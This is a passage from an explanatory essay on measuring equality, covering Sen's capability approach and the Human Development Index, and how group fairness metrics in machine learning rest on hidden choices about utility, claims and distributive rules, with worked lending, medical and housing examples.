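(Fayard and colleagues print 7 for Ben in the third row, but correctly use 8 in their later calculations.) Each of the three people comes first under some version of the new method, although nobody disputes what their options are or how good each option is. The disagreement is about how much variety matters compared with having one very good option. The method has the advantage of making this explicit, but it doesn't determine which φ to use, and Fayard and colleagues leave how to find a person's φ to future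 work. The calculation is also hard, because with more than two functionings, the number of steps in their exact procedure roughly doubles with each further option that no other option beats.

Fayard and colleagues also assume that an option adds nothing if another is at least as good in every respect. Someone who can walk to work, they say, gains no freedom from being able to hop there on one leg. But on a scale of nourishment, fasting is also an option of this kind, so a prison that force-fed a hunger striker would take away nothing of value. They could answer that the list of functionings has to be complete and should include protest or religious observance. That is reasonable, but then nobody can rank the sets correctly until they have settled the list.

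Other economists have assumed that each set already has a score. Basu and López-Calva describe a proof by Carmen Herrero that six conditions on sharing out goods, including that nobody's identity should matter, lead to leximin applied to capability scores. Someone who has the scores can use the theorem to decide how to distribute goods, but it doesn't provide a way to obtain them.

### What about options that people don't take?

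Even a perfect ranking would need data on what people could have done, but statistics mostly record what they did. Basu and López-Calva mention someone who spent the winter in Poland instead of Florida. This person may have preferred Poland, lacked the money or failed to get a visa, and a record of their location can't distinguish these cases. An interviewer could ask, but people who have never had an option may not know whether they would take it.

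Walby considers the difficulty insurmountable. She cites Robeyns, who says that nobody can tell which lives people would choose if society stopped expecting different things of each sex. Robeyns suggests starting from groups instead and treating inequality in what they achieve as a sign of inequality in what they are able to achieve. An individual may have unusual tastes, but there is often no reason to think two large groups differ much in what they want.

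This evidence is stronger for some functionings than for others. In the 1980s, Sen found that women and girls in India died at higher rates than men and boys at most ages below 35, and that they used medical services less. Hardly anyone chooses to die young, so the difference in death rates is strong evidence of a difference in capability. A gap in part-time work is much weaker evidence, since some people want part-time work and others take it because they can't find childcare.

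Walby concludes that if researchers can't separate capabilities from functionings in their data, the distinction is less useful for measuring justice. This conclusion seems too pessimistic. Someone who knows the distinction can see that the figures on early deaths need little further explanation and that the figures on part-time work need a good deal.

### Two official measures

The Human Development Index is the most prominent attempt to put these ideas to use. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced it in 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by economic growth alone. It has three parts: health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, and convert a country's figure into a score between 0 and 1:

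score = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, the formula uses natural logarithms of all three figures, because UNDP expects each extra dollar to expand people's capabilities by less than the one before. The education score is the average of two indicators. The index is then the geometric mean of the three parts:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP works through the figures for Benin in 2023.

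| Indicator | Benin | Minimum | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60.8 years | 20 | 85 | 0.628 |
| Expected schooling of children | 10.4 years | 0 | 18 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults | 3.2 years | 0 | 15 | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $3,806 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.550 |

The education score is 0.396, halfway between the two schooling scores, and the index is (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

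The formula implies specific trade-offs among its three parts, even though their equal weights look neutral. In Benin, an extra year of life expectancy raises the index as much as about $355 more income per person does. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000 per person, an extra year raises it as much as about $6,500 does. Few people would defend valuing a year of life so much less in Benin. This valuation follows from the two minimums, the logarithm and the multiplication of the three scores, and people can use the index without stating it.

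UNDP's technical notes call the index a "summary measure of achievements" but also call each part a proxy for capabilities, and a set of UNDP slides calls the whole a "multidimensional capabilities index". The first description is more accurate, although it does not fit income. Life expectancy and schooling are achievements, and they are also fair evidence of capability, since most people want to live long and few children turn down a good school. Income is a resource, and the index converts it to capability in the same way everywhere. Sen's disabled person, A, who needs to spend 30 units on a wheelchair, would count the same as anyone else with A's income.

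The index also uses national averages. UNDP publishes a second version that lowers each part according to how unequally people share it. For Nepal in 2023, this reduces the index by about 30 percent, from 0.622 to 0.437. But the data on health, education and income come from different sources, so UNDP can't tell whether the same people do badly in all three. UNDP calls this the measure's main disadvantage. It is a serious gap because a capability set consists of what one person can combine. A country where half the people have long lives and the other half have good schooling could get the same result as one where half have both and half have neither.

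Even so, the index is still useful for its original purpose. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global figure rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with annual rises of about 0.005 before 2020. People who disagree about what a capability is can still agree that this slowdown is bad.

Britain's Equality Measurement Framework, by contrast, compares groups within one country. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Government Equalities Office developed it for a review of equality every three years, and they too cited Sen. Walby finds that in practice both this framework and UNDP's measures rely on achieved functionings. Choice is a more pressing problem in the British case, because a government can attribute almost any gap between men and women to different preferences. Walby fears that talk of capability makes this explanation easier to give. An agency can guard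 against this by treating a gap in outcomes as evidence of unequal capability unless someone shows that the groups chose differently from similar options.

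## What do standard fairness metrics treat as the benefit?

A group fairness metric records only how often an automated system makes a certain decision, whereas life expectancy and schooling are close to things people value for their own sake. Anyone who uses the metric to judge fairness must therefore also assume something about what the decisions are worth to people. Binns connects this assumption to the debate over the currency of equality. In this view, outcomes such as "approved" and "refused" matter because they help or hinder people in getting something valuable that they should share more or less equally. Welfare, resources and capabilities are rival accounts of what that is. Binns thinks different currencies may matter in different settings. If so, a gap in decision rates that is serious for loans could be trivial for film recommendations.

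Most people who use these metrics never state what they assume. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) works out the assumptions behind the common metrics by building a general framework and identifying which choices within it lead to each metric.

### Four choices behind a metric

The framework requires four moral choices: how much each possible result benefits or harms the decision subject, which social groups to compare, which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and what distributive rule to apply. Baumann and colleagues restrict the comparison to groups in which membership is plausibly a direct or indirect cause of inequality, such as those defined by gender or race. This makes an auditor less likely to treat a coincidence as an injustice.

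A *utility matrix* records the benefits and harms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates the framework, gives a simple one for loans.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | +10 | −5 |
| Refused | −1 | 0 |

A borrower who repays can use the money as planned, while one who defaults ends up in debt. If the bank refuses a creditworthy applicant, that person loses a little time, assuming another bank will lend. Refusing someone who would have defaulted leaves that person no better or worse off. The numbers are illustrative, and in practice Baumann expects representatives of the people affected to choose them in discussion with experts.

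In the framework, each value is w with two subscripts, the decision and then the outcome, where 1 means approval or repayment and 0 means refusal or default. In the loan matrix, w₁₁ is 10, w₁₀ is −5, w₀₁ is −1 and w₀₀ is 0. A group's average benefit is the average of these values over its members. In the earlier example, multiplying each value by the number of Group A applicants in that cell gives an average of (42 × 10 − 8 × 5 − 18 × 1 + 32 × 0) / 100 = 3.62. Group B's average is 2.22. The bank approves half of each group, but applicants in Group A benefit more on average because fewer of them default.

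### Deriving the metrics

An auditor who compares approval rates ignores this difference. To get approval rates from the framework, suppose that approval has the same value, w₁, whether or not the person repays, and that refusal has the same value, w₀, in both cases. A group's average benefit is then

w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × approval rate

If approval is worth w₁ and refusal w₀ in every group, and the two values differ, two groups have equal average benefits exactly when they have equal approval rates. This holds for any such values, whether 1 and 0 or 50 and 20. Equal approval rates therefore amount to equal benefit if a loan is equally good for everyone who gets one and all applicants have the same claim to it. On these assumptions, a loan that ends in default is worth as much to the borrower as one that pays for a van and doubles their earnings.

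The second derivation counts only people who would repay. Their average benefit is

w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × true positive rate

so it is equal between groups exactly when the true positive rates are. Computer scientists call this condition "equality of opportunity". The two values for people who would default have dropped out of the formula. Someone who thinks that default ruins lives and someone who thinks it does little harm will get the same result from this metric, because neither can enter their view in it.

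For predictive parity, which means equal positive predictive values, the people with a claim are those whom the bank approved. Their average benefit is

w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × positive predictive value

Here the benefit is the difference between repaying a loan and defaulting on it. The table describes these three metrics and two others that Baumann and colleagues derive in the same way. All five metrics use equality as the distributive rule, so the values must be the same for all groups.

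| What is equal between groups | Who has a claim | What counts as the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Everyone | Being approved, whatever happens next |
| Approval rate among people alike in some legitimate respect, such as income | People alike in that respect | Being approved, whatever happens next |
| True positive rate | People who would repay | Being approved |
| False positive rate | People who would default | Being approved, which may be a harm |
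| Positive predictive value | People the bank approved | Repaying instead of defaulting |

The choice of claim condition can reverse a fairness verdict even when everyone accepts the same utility matrix. With Baumann's loan values, the average benefits in the two groups are as follows.

| Who has a claim | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.62 | 2.22 |
| Applicants who would repay | 6.70 | 7.80 |
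| Applicants the bank approved | 7.60 | 4.60 |

Group B does worse if everyone has a claim, better if only creditworthy applicants do, and worse again if only approved applicants do, even though the decisions and the value placed on a loan are the same in all three cases.

Predictive parity is an odd principle for distributing benefits, because the bank decides who has a claim. If the bank becomes stricter with Group B and approves only 25 people, of whom 21 would repay, the group's positive predictive value rises from 64 to 84 percent and matches Group A's. But the chance of a loan for creditworthy applicants in Group B falls from 80 to 52.5 percent, and the group's average benefit falls from 2.22 to 1.71. The bank has achieved parity by refusing 25 more people, who on Baumann's values would have gained on average from approval, even though 14 of them would have defaulted. Predictive parity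 is easier to defend as a requirement that approval be equally good evidence of repayment in every group, which concerns the system's accuracy rather than the benefits it distributes.

### Who has a claim?

Baumann and colleagues allow claims to rest on desert, need or merit, and don't say which is right. Binns discusses one way to choose, the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different "spheres" of social life have their own standards of fairness. Requiring people to pass a test before they can vote seems wrong even if everyone may take it, because voting rights shouldn't depend on talent or effort, but a test for job applicants seems acceptable. In the framework's terms, every citizen has an equal claim to a vote, while being qualified may be a reasonable claim condition for a job. Binns also suggests that airport security staff might have to search all groups at equal rates, even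 if the groups pose different risks, so that no part of society feels singled out.

Equal true positive rates fit the job test better than they fit the vote, but the claim condition can be challenged in employment and lending too. Someone may be likely to default because they grew up poor or because employers have discriminated against people like them. An auditor who counts only applicants who would repay takes these facts as given. Binns raises a similar worry about COMPAS, whose inputs included crime in a person's family, social circle and neighbourhood. People often don't choose these, so philosophers who want to remove the effects of luck would object to the resulting inequalities. Binns thinks the history behind unequal rates of reoffending should influence the choice of metric but can't settle it alone.

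Kuppler and colleagues argue that fairness metrics based on equality of opportunity are suitable only when people should get what they deserve. Their example is an employment agency that can't offer every jobseeker a place on a support programme. If past contributions make people deserving, the agency might check that equally deserving men and women have the same chance of a place. But if it wants to help everyone whose resources fall below some minimum, or to give priority to those in the greatest hardship, it needs to know what people already have.

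Standard metrics don't count what people already have. Suppose one group of jobseekers has average savings of 10 units and another has 2, and a place on the programme is worth 4. If half of each group gets a place, the averages rise to 12 and 4, and the gap is still 8. Baumann and colleagues call the standard metrics egalitarian because they require equality between groups. Kuppler and colleagues deny that such metrics serve egalitarianism, by which they mean reducing inequality in people's total resources. Both descriptions are accurate, since the places are distributed equally but the gap in total resources doesn't change.

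The framework can express other distributive rules. *Maximin* makes the worst-off group's average benefit as large as possible. A *prioritarian* rule gives extra weight to that group's average, and a *sufficientarian* rule requires every group's average to reach some minimum. But all three rules apply to averages, and Baumann and colleagues admit that comparing averages can hide differences within groups. If half of a group's members have 9 units and half have 1, the average is 5, which meets a minimum of 4. Kuppler and colleagues state the sufficiency principle for individuals, so their agency would help everyone who has only 1.

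### A treatment that harms some of the people who get it

Baumann and colleagues use a medical example to show how equal approval rates can go wrong. A hospital has a new cancer drug that helps some patients and causes serious side effects in others. The benefit is measured in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of one year of full health. A treated patient scores 0 without side effects and −0.8 with them, while an untreated patient scores −0.4.

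In the 2023 paper, the drug cures cancer. Baumann's thesis changes the example so that every patient is expected to die within a year and the drug can only improve that year. The later version fits the numbers better, because a patient who could be cured might well accept one very bad year to gain many good ones.

The hospital can't tell in advance who will have side effects, but it can estimate each patient's probability, p, of avoiding them. A treated patient's expected score is −0.8 × (1 − p), which equals the untreated score of −0.4 when p is 0.5, so the drug is worth taking only when p is above 0.5. The hospital uses the same cutoff for reasons of cost. Patients from a minority group are more likely to suffer side effects because the drug's clinical trials used unrepresentative volunteers, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

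Someone might object that all patients deserve the drug equally, so the hospital should treat both groups at the same rate. In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, each group has 100 patients. In the majority, 60 have a probability of 0.8 and 40 have 0.3. In the minority, 30 have 0.7, 30 have 0.4 and 40 have 0.2.

| Policy | Majority treated | Minority treated | Majority's average | Minority's average |
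|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone above 0.5 | 60 | 30 | −0.256 | −0.352 |
| Treat more of the minority | 60 | 60 | −0.256 | −0.376 |
| Meet halfway | 45 | 45 | −0.292 | −0.364 |
| Treat fewer of the majority | 30 | 30 | −0.328 | −0.352 |

Treating 30 more minority patients makes the minority worse off, because each of those patients has only a 0.4 probability of avoiding side effects. Treating fewer majority patients harms the majority and helps nobody. Combining the two changes harms both groups. The objector is right that all the patients have an equal claim, but it is a claim to better health, which the drug doesn't give to everyone.

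Philosophers call it *levelling down* when a policy achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In a simple example from Kuppler and colleagues, a strict egalitarian must prefer giving two people 1 unit each to giving one person 1 and the other 10. An egalitarian can reply that the equal allocation is better in one respect but worse overall, since equality isn't the only value. Engineers can't give this reply if they program equality as a condition the system must always meet.

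In the example, Baumann and colleagues measure health instead of treatment and replace equality with maximin. These changes solve different problems. Measuring health is enough to reject the second policy, which widens the gap in health from 0.096 to 0.12. But someone who wants the groups to be equally healthy would still level down, treating only 20 majority patients so that the majority's average falls to −0.352, the same as the minority's.

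Maximin doesn't require this, but it doesn't forbid it either. The minority's average can't rise above −0.352, so the worst-off group does equally well whether the hospital treats 20 majority patients or 60. Maximin permits both. Leximin, the rule Sen discussed, breaks the tie in favour of treating 60, and so does a prioritarian rule that gives the majority's health some weight. Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a guarantee that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (Their sentence has "better off", but only "worse off" would prevent levelling down.)

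Another answer to the levelling-down objection is that the hospital should get better data instead of making anyone worse off. This seems right in this case, since the minority's trouble began with the clinical trials. But Baumann and colleagues reply that better data won't remove inequalities in society, so the choice between rules will often remain.

The example also depends on the hospital's cutoff coinciding with the point where treatment stops helping patients, so that treating anyone beyond it does harm. In lending, these two points often differ. In Baumann's loan example, the bank charges 10 percent interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.91. Under the loan matrix, an applicant gains on average from approval whenever that probability is above 0.31. A bank that lowered its threshold for a disadvantaged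 group from 0.91 to 0.8 would therefore help the additional borrowers at its own expense. Whether equal approval rates harm the group they are meant to help depends on what approval is worth to the people who narrowly miss it.

### Why a fair system might refuse the best candidates

Measuring consequences instead of approvals can also produce strange results. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) asked which decision rules give the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's gains and fairness to groups. A trade-off is best, or *Pareto-optimal*, if improving either one would make the other worse. They considered every possible decision rule, including random choice and rules that consider a person's group.

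The best rules always apply a threshold to each person's probability of success, and each group may have its own threshold. The proof shows that, under any other rule, slightly changing a group's decisions at two levels of probability can increase the decision-maker's gain while keeping the group's average benefit the same. But the threshold may be a maximum, so that the system selects people below it and refuses those who are more likely to succeed.

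Their synthetic example has two groups of equal size. The average probability of success is 45 percent in Group 0 and 62.5 percent in Group 1. The decision-maker gains 1 from selecting someone who succeeds and loses 0.5 from selecting someone who fails. The person selected gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 by failing. If a person is refused, both the decision-maker and that person get 0. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average benefits. The expected results of selecting four people with different probabilities of success show how the decision-maker can reduce this gap.

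| Probability of success | Decision-maker's expected gain | Person's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.85 | +0.80 |

A decision-maker who ignores fairness selects everyone with a probability above one third, and Group 1 benefits more. Raising the threshold for Group 0 can narrow the gap, since people with probabilities between one third and one half lose on average by being selected. This helps only a little, so the decision-maker must also reduce Group 1's benefit.

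The decision-maker can lower Group 1's total benefit with the smallest loss by selecting members who will probably fail. Selecting someone with a 0.2 probability of success loses the decision-maker 0.20 and lowers the group's benefit by 0.60, a loss of 0.33 per unit of benefit removed. Once everyone in Group 1 has been selected, the decision-maker has to start refusing people to lower the benefit further. Refusing someone at 0.6 loses 0.40 and removes only 0.20 of benefit, or 2 per unit. Refusing someone at 0.9 loses 0.85 and removes 0.80, or about 1.06 per unit, so the decision-maker refuses the most promising people first.

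Wilms and Heitz find that the switch happens when the gap is about 0.18, where the threshold for Group 0 is 0.42 and the system selects everyone in Group 1. To make the gap any smaller, the best rule selects people in Group 1 only if their probability of success is below some maximum. At full equality, this rule leaves the decision-maker considerably better off than one that selects the more promising people in both groups.

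They point out that the benefits in this example could be realistic for a treatment that saves the lives of people who have a disease and seriously harms people who don't. A hospital that followed the rule would refuse the treatment to the patients in Group 1 who most needed it and give it to others whom it would probably harm. This is an extreme form of levelling down, since the hospital equalises the groups' average benefits largely by choosing the wrong patients in one of them.

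The reversal can't happen when the metric is the approval rate. Every approval counts as the same benefit, so refusing any one person lowers the group's rate by the same amount, and the decision-maker will refuse those least likely to succeed. When the metric compares average benefit across whole groups, the reversal is possible only if some people can expect to gain from being selected and others to lose, as in the cancer example. Wilms and Heitz note that earlier work had also found the reversal with predictive parity. Under that metric, a bank can reduce the share of its approved customers who repay by turning away the safest applicants.

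A more accurate account of benefit can therefore lead to worse decisions if the distributive rule is still equality. Maximin avoids this problem in the example. Group 0 is worse off, and its average benefit is highest with a threshold of one half. Harming Group 1 would not make the decisions fairer under maximin, so Group 1's threshold can stay at one third. An auditor who replaces approval rates with a utility matrix should also reconsider the distributive rule.

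Removing group membership from the data doesn't necessarily prevent a system from using different thresholds for different groups. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing algorithm on US census data, using it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm searched for good trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates, without access to the protected characteristic. When it reduced the gap in selection rates, it still behaved much as if it had a lower threshold for one group than for the other, presumably because other features revealed group membership. This is a single case, and Wilms and Heitz leave the question of how general it is to future research. Their theorem also covers only one measure of fairness at a time, so it doesn't apply to a system that must equalise both true and false positive rates.

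### What is the utility?

Some ideas of fairness don't fit the framework. One metric, which resembles Dworkin's envy test, measures whether each group prefers the decisions it gets to those it would have got as a member of the other group. It therefore compares a group's benefit with what the same group might have had, not with another group's benefit. Baumann and colleagues also see no clear way to include the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory, in which the justice of people's holdings depends on how they acquired them.

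Baumann and colleagues refer to Sen's lecture and answer "equality of what?" with "utility", by which they mean any benefit or harm to the decision subject. The numbers in the matrix represent this utility. In the cancer example it is health, which Sen would call a functioning. In the loan example it combines money to spend, debt and wasted time. Someone who cares about resources could fill in the matrix with sums of money, and someone who cares about welfare could use reported satisfaction. A capability theorist might record whether a loan for a van enables the borrower to get to work. The framework would process all of these in the same way.

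In the thesis, Baumann comes closest to defining these values by explaining that they matter only because they express "how morally beneficial or harmful a consequence is" compared with another. Sen's objection to using utility numbers as moral weights therefore applies to these values too. If a panel enters −5 for default because its members think default matters half as much as a successful loan, the matrix records their judgement but no reason for it.

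This damages the framework less than it damaged utilitarianism, because Baumann and colleagues want to make people's assumptions visible so that others can dispute them. An applicant can dispute the −5 much more easily than an approval rate in which defaults implicitly count as successes. But the framework doesn't determine whether a panel should base the numbers on borrowers' feelings, their bank balances or what the loan enables them to do.

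In a footnote, Baumann and colleagues cite Sen's work on conversion as a reason to give each group its own matrix, since a loan of the same size might do more for people in one group than in another. Even then, everyone in a group who has the same decision and outcome would get the same value. If an auditor compares men with women, for example, and Sen's disabled person, A, repays a loan, A gets the same value as any other borrower of the same sex who repays, even if A has to spend most of the money on a wheelchair. The framework allows values for each individual in principle, but these are harder to define, and Wilms and Heitz's theorem doesn't cover them.

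## How does the choice of utility measure change the verdict?

A utility matrix can hold any numbers, so a verdict about fairness may depend on which numbers go into it. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 60 in each. In Group A, 72 applicants would repay, including 54 of the 60 approved. In Group B, 56 would repay, including 42 of the 60 approved. Both groups have an approval rate of 60 percent and a true positive rate of 75 percent (54/72 and 42/56). An auditor who used either metric would find nothing unfair.

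Suppose also that each loan buys a van the borrower needs for work, and that people who default lose the van and still owe money. The auditor could then score the same decisions using several utility measures.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a loan | 60 | 60 |
| People who keep the van | 54 | 42 |
| Repaid loans minus twice the number of defaults | 42 | 6 |

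The bank distributes equal resources if the loans are the same size. Having a van for work is closer to a functioning, and fewer people in Group B achieve it. The last row also includes the harm of default, with values of +1 for a repaid loan, −2 for a default and 0 for a refusal. The average benefit is then 0.42 in Group A and 0.06 in Group B.

The bank could help Group B by lending to fewer of its members. If it approves only 40, of whom 34 repay, the group's average rises to (34 − 12)/100 = 0.22. The approval rates are then 60 and 40 percent, and the true positive rate in Group B falls from 75 to 61 percent. Of the 20 people who no longer get a loan, 12 would have defaulted and are better off without it. The other 8 would have repaid and are worse off, even though their group's average has gone up.

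Whether this change helps Group B depends on the −2 assigned to a default. If a default did less than two thirds as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the stricter policy would lower the group's average. It would also lower the average under Baumann's loan values, which include −1 for refusing someone who would repay.

| Values | Group A, 60 approved | Group B, 60 approved | Group B, 40 approved |
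|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −2, 0 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| +10, −5, −1, 0 | 4.92 | 3.16 | 2.88 |

Both sets of values rank a repaid loan above a refusal and a refusal above a default. They differ in the distances between these outcomes, which is enough to reverse the advice to the bank. The comparison between the groups depends less on the choice of values. When the bank approves 60 in each group and a refusal counts as 0, Group A has the higher utility under any values that rank repaying above defaulting.

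### Multiplying one group's benefits by seven

All these comparisons assume that a repaid loan is worth as much to someone in Group B as to someone in Group A. Suppose instead that repaying and defaulting both matter seven times as much in Group B, with utilities of 7 and −14. Group B's average is then 7 × 0.06 = 0.42, and the original gap disappears.

The bank could not test this by watching what borrowers do, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by seven changes none of their choices, including choices between risks. On either set of values, an applicant who wants the highest expected benefit will take a loan if the chance of repaying it is above two thirds.

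Multiplying both groups' utilities by seven is harmless by comparison. The averages become 2.94 and 0.42, which are still unequal. Rescaling both groups by the same factor never changes whether their averages are equal. It does change the size of the gap, here from 0.36 to 2.52, so a regulation that tolerated gaps of up to 0.5 could not be applied until someone had fixed the unit.

Economists classify theories of welfare by which changes to the utility numbers make no real difference under each theory. The more changes a theory allows, the fewer comparisons between people it can support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main possibilities.

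| Changes that make no real difference | What can be compared between people |
|---|---|
| Multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number, and adding a different constant to each | Nothing |
| Multiplying everyone's by the same number, but adding different constants | Gains and losses |
| Multiplying everyone's by the same number and adding the same constant | Gains and losses, and who is better off |

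The lending example measures benefit as a gain over being refused, so it needs only the comparisons in the middle row. Someone who wants the two groups' lives to go equally well overall needs those in the last row.

An auditor can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reviews which rules remain available without such comparisons. Arrow proved that no satisfactory rule can produce a ranking for society from individual rankings alone. Sen showed that knowing the relative sizes of each person's own gains doesn't help if those gains can't be compared with other people's. Of the standard rules the paper discusses, only one that always follows a single person's wishes can work with individual rankings alone. A group average already compares people, since it adds up the benefits of different borrowers. Anyone who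 thinks Groups A and B can't be compared should therefore also doubt that two borrowers within Group A can be.

How we could justify a common scale depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure pleasure, a common scale is hard to justify because each person can feel only their own. If they measure how well people's preferences are satisfied, one possibility is the *zero-one rule*, which gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best outcome a 1. In the lending example, default becomes 0, refusal two thirds and a repaid loan 1. Multiplying Group B's values by seven beforehand doesn't change these values, and the averages are 0.81 and 0.69.

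The zero-one rule assumes that the best and worst outcomes are equally far apart for everyone. The encyclopedia questions whether this is fair when one person is satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, and adapted preferences raise the same worry. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman has not shown the rule to be the only way, and that other plausible accounts of well-being would also fail if they had to permit ethically acceptable comparisons.

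Resources and functionings are easier to compare across people than utility is, because dollars and years of schooling come in the same units for everyone. But this solves the problem only for someone who thinks dollars or years of schooling are what should be equal. Sen pointed out that the same sum of money does less for a person who needs a wheelchair than for one who doesn't.

A regulator might also simply decide to use a common scale. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024), a technical study of the tolerances that auditors allow, takes this approach. It treats its utilities as "common benchmark valuations" and doesn't suppose that everyone experiences an outcome in the same way. This is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to count votes equally even though some voters care far more than others. The equal values then express a view about how people should count, so a survey of borrowers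 couldn't show that they are mistaken.

Good evidence that the groups differ would create a new difficulty, because Baumann's derivation of equal approval rates assumes that they don't. Suppose any loan, repaid or not, were worth 1 in Group A and 7 in Group B. If the bank approved 60 percent of Group A, equal average benefit would require it to approve under 9 percent of Group B. A utilitarian would instead favour Group B because it gains more from each loan, just as utilitarians favour Sen's pleasure-wizard.

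### How much people gained and how much they missed

Even with a common scale, an auditor has to choose a baseline for measuring benefit. In the lending example, the baseline is a refusal. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compare two measures with different baselines. *Improvement* is how much better someone does than they would have with the least helpful service available. *Regret* is how much worse they do than they would have with the most helpful one.

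Suppose a city offers several kinds of housing support and measures success by the chance that a household stays housed. For single adults this chance is 0.2 with the least helpful service and 0.8 with the best. For families it is 0.4 and 0.6. The city has too few places to give everyone the best service, and it considers three policies.

| Policy | Single adults' chance | Families' chance | Improvement | Regret |
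|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal improvement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Equal regret | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

(The last two columns list single adults before families.) No policy can make both improvement and regret equal across the groups. For each group, the two add up to the distance between its worst and best outcomes, which is 0.6 for single adults and 0.2 for families. The groups must therefore differ by 0.4 in improvement, in regret, or in some combination of the two. When the chances are equal, single adults have gained more than families and have also missed out on more, so someone could accurately complain that families gained less or that single adults missed out on more.

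Mashiat and colleagues prove in general that improvement and regret can both be equal only if the groups have the same average distance between their worst and best outcomes. If these averages differ, and each group has some policy that favours it by improvement, there is also a policy that favours one group by improvement and the other by regret.

Mashiat and colleagues found such conflicts in the records of 3,375 households that used a homeless service in one American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014. Caseworkers had assigned each household to transitional housing (up to two years, with intensive support), rapid rehousing (a rented home for six months) or an emergency shelter. Nobody can observe how a household would have done in all three, so an earlier statistical model had estimated its chance of returning to the homeless system within two years after each one. They used the estimated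 chance of not returning as the household's utility.

The best service beat the worst by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. Transitional housing was best for 85 percent of households without children, while rapid rehousing was best for 67 percent of those with children. Under the caseworkers' actual assignments, households without children gained 1.3 points more over their worst option than households with children did, but also fell 1.6 points further short of their best. Together these make 2.9 points, which matches the difference between 7 and 4 apart from rounding. Black men likewise gained 2 points more over their worst option than white men did, and fell 0.9 points further short of their best.

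The differences are small, and they are between estimates. A household that doesn't return to the service may also have moved away or given up asking for help. But the conflict follows from arithmetic, and better data would remove it only if they showed that the groups respond alike.

Improvement seems better for judging what difference an agency made, and regret for judging what it failed to provide. Neither measures how badly off people still are. In the example, the equal-improvement policy leaves single adults with a 0.3 chance of staying housed and families with 0.5. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would object to that, regardless of how much either group had gained or missed.

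Researchers in fair division often avoid the conflict by rescaling utilities so that everyone's greatest possible gain is 1. Improvement and regret then add up to 1 for everyone, so equalising one equalises the other. In the example, this rescaling favours the policy of equal chances, which gives both groups half of what they could gain. But it treats the families' possible gain of 0.2 as equal to the single adults' possible gain of 0.6. This is the zero-one rule again, and it has the same weakness. A policymaker may have good reason to care that one group has more to gain from a service than another.

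The verdict also depends on whether improvement is measured as a difference or a ratio. The equal-improvement policy raises both groups' chances by the same amount above their lowest level, but single adults end up with 1.5 times their lowest chance and families with only 1.25 times theirs.

Mashiat and colleagues also simulated a city that maximises total utility. The two groups had the same average utility from each service, but responses varied more within one group. The more varied group did better on all the measures, because the best way to raise the total is to serve people with unusually strong responses. About 65 percent of its members received their best service, compared with 46 percent of the other group.

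### The welfare weights behind a classifier

Computer scientists began to describe fairness in terms of welfare around 2018. Until then, most had judged a fairness requirement by how much it reduced accuracy or profit for the organisation using the program. Hu and Chen (2018) opened *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* with Sen's question and argued that judging fairness this way leaves out the people subject to the decisions.

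Their method works backwards from a program's decisions. They imagine a planner who has the same number of loans to give as the program approves. The planner wants to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility, where a person's weight is how much their utility counts. Hu and Chen ask which weights would lead the planner to choose exactly the people whom the program approves. The answer has the form

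weight = f(score) × k / (gain from a loan at this person's income)

where f rises with the program's score and k is a constant.

If two applicants have equal scores, but a loan would add 4 units to the poorer one's utility and 1 to the richer one's, a planner who weighted them equally would lend to the poorer one. The program treats them alike, so the planner can match it only by giving the richer applicant four times the weight. In general, if extra money does less for richer people, the weights have to rise with income. Hu and Chen then treat fairness requirements as changes to the weights. For example, when a bank uses a different threshold for one group, the planner's weights have to depend on group membership.

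The calculation gives people a way to criticise the decisions, because someone who would never defend counting a rich applicant four times as much has to find another defence for the program. It doesn't reveal the bank's motives, since a bank that only wants its money back will produce such weights without caring who is rich. The model also treats every loan as a benefit to the person who gets it, so it can't show that loans left 18 people in Group B worse off.

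Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that tightening a requirement of equal rates can make both groups worse off, as the hospital did when it compromised between its two groups. Someone who always prefers the program with the smaller gap will therefore sometimes prefer one that is worse for both groups.

### Fairness behind a veil of ignorance

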